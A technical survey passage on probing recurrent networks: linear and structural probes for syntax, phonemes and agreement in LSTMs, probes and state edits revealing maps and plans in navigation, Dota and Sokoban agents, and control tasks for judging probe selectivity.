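Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks allow the cleanest comparison between concepts, because they all use the same network, probe and source of sentences. The sentences came from books and were 5 to 28 words long. Each task had 100,000 sentences for training the probe and 10,000 for testing it. The network was a bidirectional LSTM, which combines an LSTM that reads from left to right with another that reads from right to left. It had two layers, with 512 neurons per layer. The probe had a hidden layer.

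The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for an LSTM trained to translate English into French. The sentence vector was either the LSTM's last state or each neuron's maximum over all steps.

| What the probe predicts | Commonest answer | Average of word vectors | LSTM, last state | LSTM, maximum over steps | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 83.5 | 80.1 | 100 |
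| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases, 20 classes | 5.0 | 68.1 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Depth of the parse tree, 8 classes | 17.9 | 37.1 | 42.4 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
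| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 62.3 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Whether two clauses are swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 85.0 |
| Whether a noun or verb has been replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 52.0 | 73.2 | 81.2 |

An automatic parser supplied the labels for tense, number, phrases and tree depth. For these tasks, the ceiling is the share of labels that a linguistically trained author judged correct in a sample of 200 sentences. A probe can exceed this ceiling by learning the parser's typical mistakes. An LSTM trained to output the same parser's trees scored 95.1% on the number of the subject, which Conneau and colleagues regard as an artefact for this reason. For the last three tasks, the ceiling is the accuracy of human judges.

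The probe for tense reached 89.5% accuracy on the LSTM's state, only slightly above the 89.1% reached with the average of word vectors. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, so a probe can succeed without identifying the main verb. The team made sure that no target verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences, but a probe can still use the other verbs. The subject's number matches that of most nouns in only 75.9% of sentences, and on this task the LSTM gains 8 points over the average of word vectors. The gains are larger for tree depth, phrase sequence and word order, which depend on how words combine.

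How one reduces a sequence of states to a single vector also changes the answer. On replaced words, the last state was near chance at 52.0%, while the maximum over steps gave 73.2%. Anyone who recorded only last states would have concluded that the LSTM was insensitive to the odd word. (An untrained LSTM did just as well on this task, which shows why such scores need further controls.)

During translation training, most probe scores levelled off early while the translations kept improving. The score for word content kept rising, but the score for length fell. The team interpreted this to mean that the network lost superficial information as it learned deeper properties of the sentence.

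### Distances in a parse tree

Predicting the depth of a parse tree requires one number per sentence. Testing whether the states encode the whole tree is more demanding. A dependency parse links every word except the root to the word it depends on. In "the keys to the cabinet vanished", "keys" depends on "vanished", "to" on "keys" and "cabinet" on "to". "Cabinet" is next to the verb in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is one link away. A network that encoded these distances could use them to match the verb with its subject.

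Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such distances in ELMo, a language model made of bidirectional LSTM layers. Their probe multiplies the difference between two words' vectors, hᵢ and hⱼ, by a learned matrix B and takes the squared length of the result:

d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training adjusts B so that this squared distance is, on average over all pairs of words in each sentence, as close as possible to the number of links between the two words. Squaring the distance suits a tree because, if every link were a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words separated by k links would be √k apart, by Pythagoras, and their squared distance would be k.

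Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by connecting all the words of a sentence with the set of links that had the smallest total distance. They then counted the correct links, ignoring their direction.

| Input to the probe | Correct links (%) | Correlation with true distances |
|---|---|---|
| No probe: link each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
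| The same vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo's first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, a transformer, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

A companion probe multiplied each word's vector by B and fitted the squared length of the result to the word's depth in the tree. In ELMo's first LSTM layer, it identified the root of the sentence 86.5% of the time.

The low score for word vectors without context shows that this probe can't learn to parse from just any informative input. The probe is also very restricted in form. A neural network trained as a parser on the same states would almost certainly recover more links, as Hewitt and Manning acknowledge, but its success would be weaker evidence of how the states are arranged.

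They also limited the number of rows in B, and so the number of directions the probe can use. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 to 128 directions, so the tree occupies a small part of ELMo's 1,024-dimensional space. Each direction can be a weighted sum of all 1,024 coordinates, so the tree may still be spread across many neurons.

ELMo's vector for a word joins the states of two LSTMs, one that has read the sentence up to that word and one that has read everything after it. The result is therefore not evidence that an LSTM builds the tree as it reads, because a left-to-right network can't determine midway through a sentence how the current word relates to words it hasn't read yet.

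### Phonemes in speech networks

A speech recogniser that maps audio to letters never receives labels for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017) tested whether such networks encode phonemes anyway. One network had seven plain recurrent layers of 1,760 neurons, and a lighter one had five LSTM layers of 600. Both were bidirectional and were trained on 1,000 hours of read English. Belinkov and Glass ran the frozen networks on another corpus, which marks where each sound begins and ends, and trained a probe with a hidden layer of 500 neurons to choose among 60 sounds at every step.

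Phoneme accuracy peaked at 37.8% in the third layer of the LSTM network and 33.7% in the fifth layer of the plain network, compared with 7.25% for always guessing the most common sound. It dropped in the highest layers of both networks. The plain network recognised speech better despite its lower phoneme accuracy, getting 12% of words wrong against the LSTM network's 15%. Belinkov and Glass suggest that the upper layers deal more with spelling than with sound. To write "bought", for instance, a network has to produce a silent "g".

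Part of the loss in accuracy comes from timing. Before the recurrent layers, two convolutional layers each halve the number of steps, so the recurrent layers produce only one state every 40 milliseconds, and a state can span the boundary between two sounds. When the networks ran without this reduction, accuracy fell less in the upper layers.

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, studied a network trained only to match spoken captions to pictures. It had five recurrent layers of 512 neurons, closely related to GRU layers. They averaged the states over the duration of each phoneme and used logistic regression to predict the phoneme from the average. Accuracy was highest for the two lowest recurrent layers, but even for the top layer it was far above the 11% achieved by always guessing the most common phoneme.

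They also ran a test that needs no trained probe. It takes three syllables, such as "be", "me" and "my", and checks whether the vector for "my" is closer to the vector for "me", with which it shares a consonant, than to the one for "be". Over 34,288 such triples, accuracy was 72% for the audio features that entered the network and 84% for the second recurrent layer. It fell to 75% at the fifth layer and 67% for the final vector, which the network compares with the picture. The lower layers' advantage therefore can't come from a probe fitted to phoneme labels.

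In a network trained on pictures, captions that sound alike may have similar states only because they often describe similar scenes. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, checked this in a similar network with GRU layers. They measured how similar pairs of captions were in their average states, phoneme sequences and pictures. In the upper layers, similarity between states predicted similarity between phoneme sequences even after they accounted for the similarity of the pictures. Probes of single steps gave weaker evidence because their results barely differed between trained and untrained recurrent networks.

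### Reference to entities

What a pronoun refers to is among the hardest concepts that researchers have probed for. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced "edge probing", in which the probe receives the vectors of two stretches of text and predicts how they are related. For a pronoun and a noun phrase, it predicts whether both refer to the same thing. The probe scored 84 out of 100 with ELMo's full vectors and 75 with its context-free word vectors. The gain was larger for labelling grammatical dependencies, where the score rose from 80 to 94.

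Context made no difference on Winograd sentences, where the score stayed at about 54. Grammar leaves the pronoun in these sentences ambiguous. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to. The general score for reference therefore probably depends a lot on easier clues, such as the rule that "they" does not normally refer to a single object.

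Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda (2020), in *Probing for Referential Information in Language Models*, found that an LSTM and a transformer were both better at grammatical constraints on pronouns than at tracking the entities under discussion. The transformer did better than the LSTM in every analysis. Both models date from 2020 or earlier, so the comparison does not settle how well newer recurrent designs track entities.

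### Grammatical number between subject and verb

Most of these studies use one vector for each word or sentence, with little analysis of how the code changes from step to step. Giulianelli and colleagues examined such changes for grammatical number. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, a language model should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest". Their two-layer LSTM chose the right form in 78.1% of natural test sentences and in 70.7% of nonsense versions, which replace the words with random ones of the same grammatical type. It made enough errors for the team to compare its states on correct and incorrect predictions.

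The table gives the average accuracy of their ten probes over the steps of the test sentences. In each cell, the left score is for sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb form, and the right score is for sentences where it preferred the incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Layer | Hidden state h | Cell state c | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
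| Lower | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.56 |
| Upper | 0.90 / 0.62 | 0.91 / 0.65 | 0.86 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.60 |

In the upper layer, the probe's accuracy on h falls from 0.90 to 0.62 when the LSTM chooses the wrong verb. This makes it more likely that the LSTM uses the grammatical number the probe decodes, but doesn't prove it, because a confusing sentence could disturb the decoded number and the choice of verb separately. The team later tested whether the LSTM uses this information directly by changing the state.

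Number can be decoded from the gates nearly as well as from the states, but this is weak evidence that number controls what the LSTM keeps or forgets. Each gate is computed from the previous hidden state, so information that is easy to decode from h can easily show up in the gates as a by-product.

The averages also hide large differences between positions in the sentence. Accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and the verb, where the current word itself marks the number, so a high score at the verb is not evidence of memory. Between the subject and the verb, the LSTM has to remember the number, often past an "attractor", a noun of the opposite number such as "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet". At the attractor, accuracy dropped and the scores for right and wrong choices diverged. The scores did not diverge in sentences without an attractor.

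### Training at one step, testing at another

The language model usually gets the verb's number right, so it must usually retain the subject's number until the verb, even where the probe does badly. To find out whether the model changes how it stores the number along the way, Giulianelli and colleagues used a method from neuroscience that arranges the scores of their step-by-step probes in a matrix, with the step a probe was trained on along one side and the step it was tested on along the other.

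A made-up state of two neurons illustrates how to read such a matrix. Let z be 1 for plural and −1 for singular, with equally many of each. Suppose the state is (z, 0) at step 1, (0, z) at steps 2 and 3, and (0, −z) at step 4. Linear probes would then score as follows:

| Probe trained at | Tested at step 1 | Tested at step 2 | Tested at step 3 | Tested at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
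| Step 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Step 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Step 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Each probe scores 1.0 on the step it was trained on (the diagonal), so the number is decodable at every step. The probes from steps 2 and 3 are interchangeable because the code is the same at both steps. The probe from step 1 reads only neuron 1, which is always zero at later steps, so there it always gives the same answer and is right half the time. At step 4, the probes from steps 2 and 3 read the correct neuron with its sign reversed, so they are always wrong, and their score of 0.0 is as good a sign of stored information as a score of 1.0. A single linear probe fitted to all four steps could get at most 75% right, because no single weight on neuron 2 works for both step 3 and step 4.

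In the real experiment, the subject was at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6, and the team probed the upper layer's cell state. For sentences that the LSTM got right, probes scored high at the step they were trained on. The LSTM uses a separate code to carry the grammatical number between subject and verb, so probes trained at any step from 1 to 5 also scored well at the others in that range, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The probe trained at step 4 transferred best.

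The LSTM may change how it encodes number because the output layer applies the same weights at every step. If the LSTM stored "plural" along a direction that raises the probability of plural verbs, it would raise that probability in the middle of a noun phrase too. Another direction could hold the number without affecting the output until a verb is due. The matrix is compatible with this explanation but doesn't test it.

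The off-diagonal scores also help rule out a shortcut. Every training sentence had an attractor of the opposite number at step 3, so a probe trained there could have decoded the attractor's number and reversed it. Such a probe would have failed at steps 1 and 2, before the attractor appeared. Since the probes did transfer across these steps, they must have relied largely on information the LSTM had kept from the subject.

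When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, accuracy on the diagonal was already lower at the subject and the word after it, so some of the errors begin before the attractor, with a poorly encoded subject. At steps 4 and 5, after the attractor, accuracy fell below chance, which fits the earlier suggestion that the state held the wrong number. A reversed code, as in the made-up matrix, could explain such scores only if the probe had been trained on a different step.

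Giulianelli and colleagues also compared components at step 4, training probes on one and testing them on the others. Number was most decodable from h and c in the upper layer, and the two encoded it similarly. This similarity is plausible because in an LSTM h = o ∘ tanh(c) and the output gate o is always positive, so each coordinate of h has the same sign as the corresponding coordinate of c.

Small differences within these matrices mean little because the test sets were small. The team aimed for 100 sentences in each but sometimes had to accept as few as 50. With 100 sentences, the standard error is about 3 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.9 and about 5 at an accuracy of 0.6. Each step also always held the same kind of word, so the matrices cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of word type.

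When a probe fails at a step where it was not trained, training a new probe there tests whether the information remains. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still present but encoded differently.

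## Probes of the memory of game-playing and navigating agents

An agent that walks through a house or plays a game gives experimenters more ways to test a probe than a language model does. A probe that decodes grammatical number from a language model can be checked mainly against the model's choice between two verb forms. An agent acts for hundreds of steps, so experimenters can edit its state and check whether it takes a particular route as a result. The simulator also records where the walls are and what the agent does next, so the labels don't depend on a parser. If experimenters remove a sense such as sight, any information about distant walls in the agent's state must come from memory.

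Probes of agents are harder to interpret because an agent's actions determine what it perceives next. Facts about the world therefore become correlated with the agent's habits. A probe for "wall on the left" could succeed just by detecting that the agent is following a wall.

All the agents below learned from rewards. Their training never included labels for the concepts that researchers later probed for.

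### A map in the memory of a blind agent

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It then moved 25 centimetres forward, turned by 10 degrees or stopped. The agents had no camera or sense of touch, and the test houses were new to them. They reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, spending most of their time close to a wall. Their average path efficiency was 62.9%, where a failed episode scores 0 and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken.

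To see how far back the agents' memory matters, the team rebuilt the state at each step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached their destination. Performance kept rising until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. The agents therefore use information from hundreds of steps earlier, but this test can't show which information.

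The team next trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final state, marking the free space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The decoder had several convolutional layers, so it was much more powerful than a linear probe. They scored each plan by the overlap between predicted and true free space, divided by the total area the two cover, and the average was 32.5%. They also moved an untrained LSTM with random weights along the same paths, and a decoder trained on its states scored 12.5%. A decoder can learn by itself what houses tend to look like. When an agent had walked along one wall, for example, the decoder drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Both decoders could learn such regularities, so the 20-point gap must come from what the trained agent stored.

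The result did not hold for agents with a depth camera, which can see the walls and so have less need to remember them. On the same measure, the untrained network's states gave a slightly better map than the trained agent's (42.9% against 40.1%), though a second measure favoured the trained agent.

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether a second agent could use the first agent's memory. After the first agent had reached its goal, the second made the same journey, with its LSTM starting from the first agent's final state. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with about 72% for a second agent that started with an empty memory, so the trained agent's memory was worth about 13 points. The memory of an untrained LSTM gave no improvement over an empty one. Comparing the 85.0% with the first agent's own 62.9% would overstate the memory's value, partly because the test left out journeys that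 the first agent had failed to complete. Leaving those out would raise the first agent's score to about 66%.

The second agent cut out detours and sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. The memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start. A recording of the first agent's moves would not explain these results, but they are still closer to evidence of decodability than of use. The second agent learned to decode the transplanted state during its own training, much like a probe, so its success doesn't prove that the first agent navigated with the same map.

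### Ten neurons for collisions

A blind agent finds walls by bumping into them, and it has to infer each collision from having moved less than a full forward step. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect whether an agent's last action had caused a collision, and it was 98% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe read 3,072 neurons, counting the hidden and cell states of all three layers. The team then retrained it with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero and kept the ten neurons with the largest weights. With only these ten, accuracy was still 96%. In a two-dimensional plot of their values, the steps formed four clusters: collisions, forward moves without a collision, and two kinds of turn.

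So a small part of the state is enough to decode collisions. Detecting a collision is also easy, since the network only needs to compare its current position with the previous one. Neurons outside these ten may also carry the information, because this kind of penalty tends to drop neurons that duplicate each other. The team doesn't report switching the ten neurons off, so we don't know whether the agents' wall-following depends on them.

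### Facts and forecasts in team games

In capture the flag, two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play it in the video game Quake III Arena and probed their internal states. According to KDnuggets' *The Emergence of Cooperative and Competitive AI Agents* (2019), they tested about 200 features, including whether the agent was holding the flag. Facts about the flags became decodable earlier in training than facts about tagging opponents or about the teammate's situation. The researchers also found single neurons that tracked some of these facts. A forum post, *Google AI Achieves Human-Level Performance in Quake III Arena*, quotes two examples, a neuron that is active when the other team has taken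 the agent's flag and another that is active when a teammate is holding a flag.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for information about the future. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base, and it controls each character with an LSTM. A game lasts about 40 minutes, but training processed it in slices of 34 seconds, so the outcome of a plan often lay outside the slice. Raiman and colleagues solved this problem with labels that decay over time. For an event such as the fall of a tower, the label at step t is

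yₜ = max(γ·yₜ₊₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1 − 1/900. A game step takes about 0.13 seconds, so the label is about 0.78 when the event is 30 seconds away and 0.47 when it is 90 seconds away. At the end of a slice, the decoder's own prediction stands in for the unknown future.

The multilayer decoders predicted which buildings would fall, where a character would go, how much gold it would earn, whether it would soon kill or die, and which team would win. In a match against the world champions, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second match, when an opponent came to defend a tower, the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue.

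Raiman and colleagues interpret forecasts of this kind, 30 to 90 seconds ahead, as evidence of planning. But the decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and those predictions kept improving until the end of training, long after predictions of the team's own targets had peaked. An LSTM can't plan its opponents' moves, so at least some of the decoded information must be a forecast from the current position. The same could be true of the team's own moves, since a good spectator can often tell which tower will fall next without knowing anyone's plans. Raiman and colleagues did not report a decoder given only the game's observations, which would have measured how much a spectator could predict, and they did not edit the LSTM's state.

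### Reading a planned route in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better setting for separating plans from forecasts. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard recurrent agent for this game, called DRC, has three convolutional LSTM layers. In each of h and c, a layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them from that square and its neighbours using the same weights everywhere. One of these 32 numbers, taken across the whole board, is called a channel. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

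Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested two concepts, each defined for a single square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each takes the value up, down, left, right or never. The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode.

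Suppose the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then one square down. The correct label is "right" for the box's square and the next one, "down" for the one after that, and "never" for squares that no box will leave. After the first push, the starting square's label changes to "never", unless another box will pass through later. A linear probe with 160 weights uses the 32 numbers at a square to predict which of the five labels (the four directions and "never") it has. Applying the same probe to every square gives a board of arrows, which usually join up into routes from boxes to targets.

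Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged it over the five values. Probes of the network's state did far better than linear probes of the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probe's input helped a great deal with the raw board but hardly at all with the state, so the network stores the plan for a square mostly at that square.

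A strong enough probe could also compute a solution from the raw board, so the comparison shows that the network has already computed one and stored it in a form that a linear probe can decode.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) probed another network of the same design on harder levels. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100. It identified at least 90% of the box moves 50 steps before they happened.

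### More time to think

If the arrows are a plan in progress, they should improve when the network has more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, and the F1 scores for both concepts rose over the 15 extra ticks this gave it. In their illustrations, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked. The F1 score measures agreement with what the agent later does, so a rising score could mean only that the agent is settling on a bad plan. But the agents also play better with more time. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, standing still for six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it played without it.

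Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps, although each step reduces its reward. The box-direction probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at matching moments in other episodes. This is weak evidence that the network uses the extra time to compute, since the score was lower when the circles began (51 against 68) and so had more room to rise. Stronger evidence comes from making the agent stand still for the same number of steps whenever it was about to walk in a circle. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps. The walking itself therefore seems to matter less than the computation the network does in the meantime.

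### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the decoded plan by editing the cell state. At a chosen square they added the probe's weight vector for a value k to the 32 numbers there:

g′ = g + wₖ.

The experiment used levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set of 200 levels the agent had to walk along one of the routes, and in another set of 200 it had to push a box along one of them. The levels in each set were made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. Each edit added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to one square to start the agent or the box on the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control edits used random vectors of similar length instead. The table shows success rates in per cent.

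| Edited layer | Walking route, probe's vectors | Walking route, random vectors | Box route, probe's vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors often succeeded too, perhaps because anything that disrupts the short route favours the only alternative, but the probe's vectors still did much better in most cases. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan on unedited squares also changed to follow the long route. We would expect this if the network builds its plan by extending what is already in its state.

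Taufeeque and colleagues made a stricter test on the hardest standard levels, where they tried to change single moves. Adding a fixed vector can push the state too far or not far enough, so they made the smallest change that brings the probe's score p·h for the desired direction up to a set value α:

h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²)·max(0, α − p·h).

If the score is 5 and α is 30, the edit adds 25·p/‖p‖², which raises the score to 30. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Besides the two directions, they tested which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next.

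| Concept | Probe's F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended (%) | Best of the alternatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The last column counts a success if any of the alternative values worked. The team added it because the network seemed to resist edits that would push a box into a dead end. However, at the average success rates, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 87%, 20%, 16% and 13% of the time, which is close to the numbers in that column. The column therefore adds little evidence that the network resists such edits, though it may do so.

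The next box can be decoded about as well as the agent's direction, and editing either one has little effect. Both may largely be by-products of the plan for the boxes, like the decodable length in the bracket network, since a box's planned path determines where the agent must stand to push it.

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent in over 90% of their walking levels, while edits to the agent's direction worked only 7.1% of the time here, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step, over several squares, in levels designed to leave open the choice between two walking routes. On hard levels, the agent is often pushing a box, and then the plan for the box determines its next step.

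### A plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the probes had been more complicated than necessary. They inspected all 96 channels of h in the three layers by eye and found that many represent one direction of movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right. They labelled 20 channels for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions, and called these 59 the path channels. The other 37 represented the next action, the positions of objects or nothing they could identify.

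The original labels describe only the next push across a square, so they miss some of the information in these channels when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The network stores the second push in separate long-term channels and copies it to the short-term channels after the first box has crossed.

The team tested the labels by removing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute their values from the current input. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the team also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

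They then edited the channels directly, counting an edit as a success if it made the agent take any of the alternative actions. Edits to box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% in the best case for the earlier probes. Edits to agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7%. The paper argues that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of an edit along the probe's direction was wasted. That explanation fits the results for the agent's movements well, but the difference for box movements is within the margins of error. The 53.2% for agent channels is probably too low, since the team did not exclude moments when the agent was pushing a box.

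Because the team could read the plan from single channels, they could also study how it forms. The weights between path channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. When the team forced these values to be positive in a test level, the network kept planning a route through the wall. In 2024 the team had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and comparing their values, because they found no stored value for each plan. The later work suggests that the comparison happens in the channels, where competing directions at a square suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

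In this network, replacing the cell state carried over from the previous step with its average lowered performance by only 21%, while doing the same to h left the agent unable to solve any level. The two look very similar, so a probe could decode the plan from both without showing that the network relies mainly on h to carry it forward. This may be different in Bush and colleagues' network, where edits to the cell state worked well.

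The neat match between channels and directions is probably due partly to the design of DRC, which lays out its state like the board. The team found similar channels in four more networks, but all of them had this design. In an ordinary LSTM or GRU, neurons aren't tied to particular places, and a plan may be represented only by combinations of many neurons.

### A route stored along a few directions

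In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a GRU agent to find a goal in random 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the 3-by-3 area around it. After reaching the goal, the agent started again in the same maze with its memory intact. It typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a good route. It then repeated that route, and its hidden state followed a closed loop in step with the agent's movement.

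To relate these loops to the routes, Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of neurons and a weighted sum of route features that correlate as strongly as possible across many mazes, then a second such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for the first ten pairs. With random states generated to produce the same actions, they dropped sharply after three pairs. The network's states therefore share more structure with the routes than is required to output the next move.

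They then took the hidden state of an agent that had settled on its route, randomised some of the directions in that state, and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode.

| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle on a route (steps) |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 |
| The settled state, unchanged | about 50 |
| Only the most correlated directions kept, the rest random | about 50 |
| Only the most correlated directions random, the rest kept | about 250 |

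Randomising all the less correlated directions left the advantage intact, so the loss in the last row must come from what the most correlated directions contained, not from random values putting the network in a state it never normally enters. Li and colleagues found these directions by comparing states with routes, so the experiment links a decodable description of the agent's behaviour to an effect on that behaviour.

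The test is still coarse. It erases or preserves the memory of a whole route at once, so it doesn't show whether the agent has stored the position of the goal, the layout of the walls or a sequence of turns, which are all correlated once the agent has settled. Separating them would require changing one without changing the others, for example by moving the remembered goal within the same remembered walls. Li and colleagues also go too far in concluding that the remaining directions are causally irrelevant to the task. They randomised the state only once, at the start of an episode, and the GRU could have restored those directions within a few steps from its input and the intact part of its memory.

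## Controls on the probe: how much of the accuracy belongs to the network

Wijmans and colleagues could draw a rough floor plan even from the state of an LSTM with random weights, so what the trained agents had learned does not explain their whole score. A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the network's training. It may have learned the concept from its own labelled examples, the current input may reveal the answer, or the state may be large enough to preserve most of the network's input. Researchers have developed controls for each possibility and tried most of them on LSTMs.

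### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how well a probe does on a task that the network can't have learned. Their control task uses the same states and the same set of labels as the real task, but assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs.

Three words are enough to build a control task. Suppose the random draw assigns "noun" to "we", "pronoun" to "fish" and "noun" to "swim" in the sentences "we fish" and "fish swim".

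| Word | Sentence | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| we | we fish | pronoun | noun |
| fish | we fish | verb | pronoun |
| fish | fish swim | noun | pronoun |
| swim | fish swim | verb | noun |

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. If the state contained only the identity of the current word, a probe could get all four control labels right but only three of the real ones, because "fish" has two real labels. Its selectivity would be −25 points. If the state contained only the part of speech, a probe could get all four real labels right but only three of the control labels, because the two verbs have different control labels. Its selectivity would be +25 points.

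For the real experiment, Hewitt and Liang probed the first LSTM layer of ELMo on English news text with 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

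The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 21.6 points on the random labels. Its small advantage on the real tags may therefore come from the probe's own capacity. Its mistakes support this explanation. It often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, perhaps because the probe itself had combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun". Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and neurons during training, did not have the same effect.

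High selectivity is not always worth the loss in accuracy. In a harder task, probes had to find each word's parent in the parse tree. The control task linked each word at random to itself, the first word or the last word of the sentence. A probe with a hidden layer found 92.3% of the real parents and 93.0% of the random ones, while a simpler probe found 89.0% and 82.4%. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might choose the more accurate probe, since the simpler one misses some of what ELMo encodes about trees.

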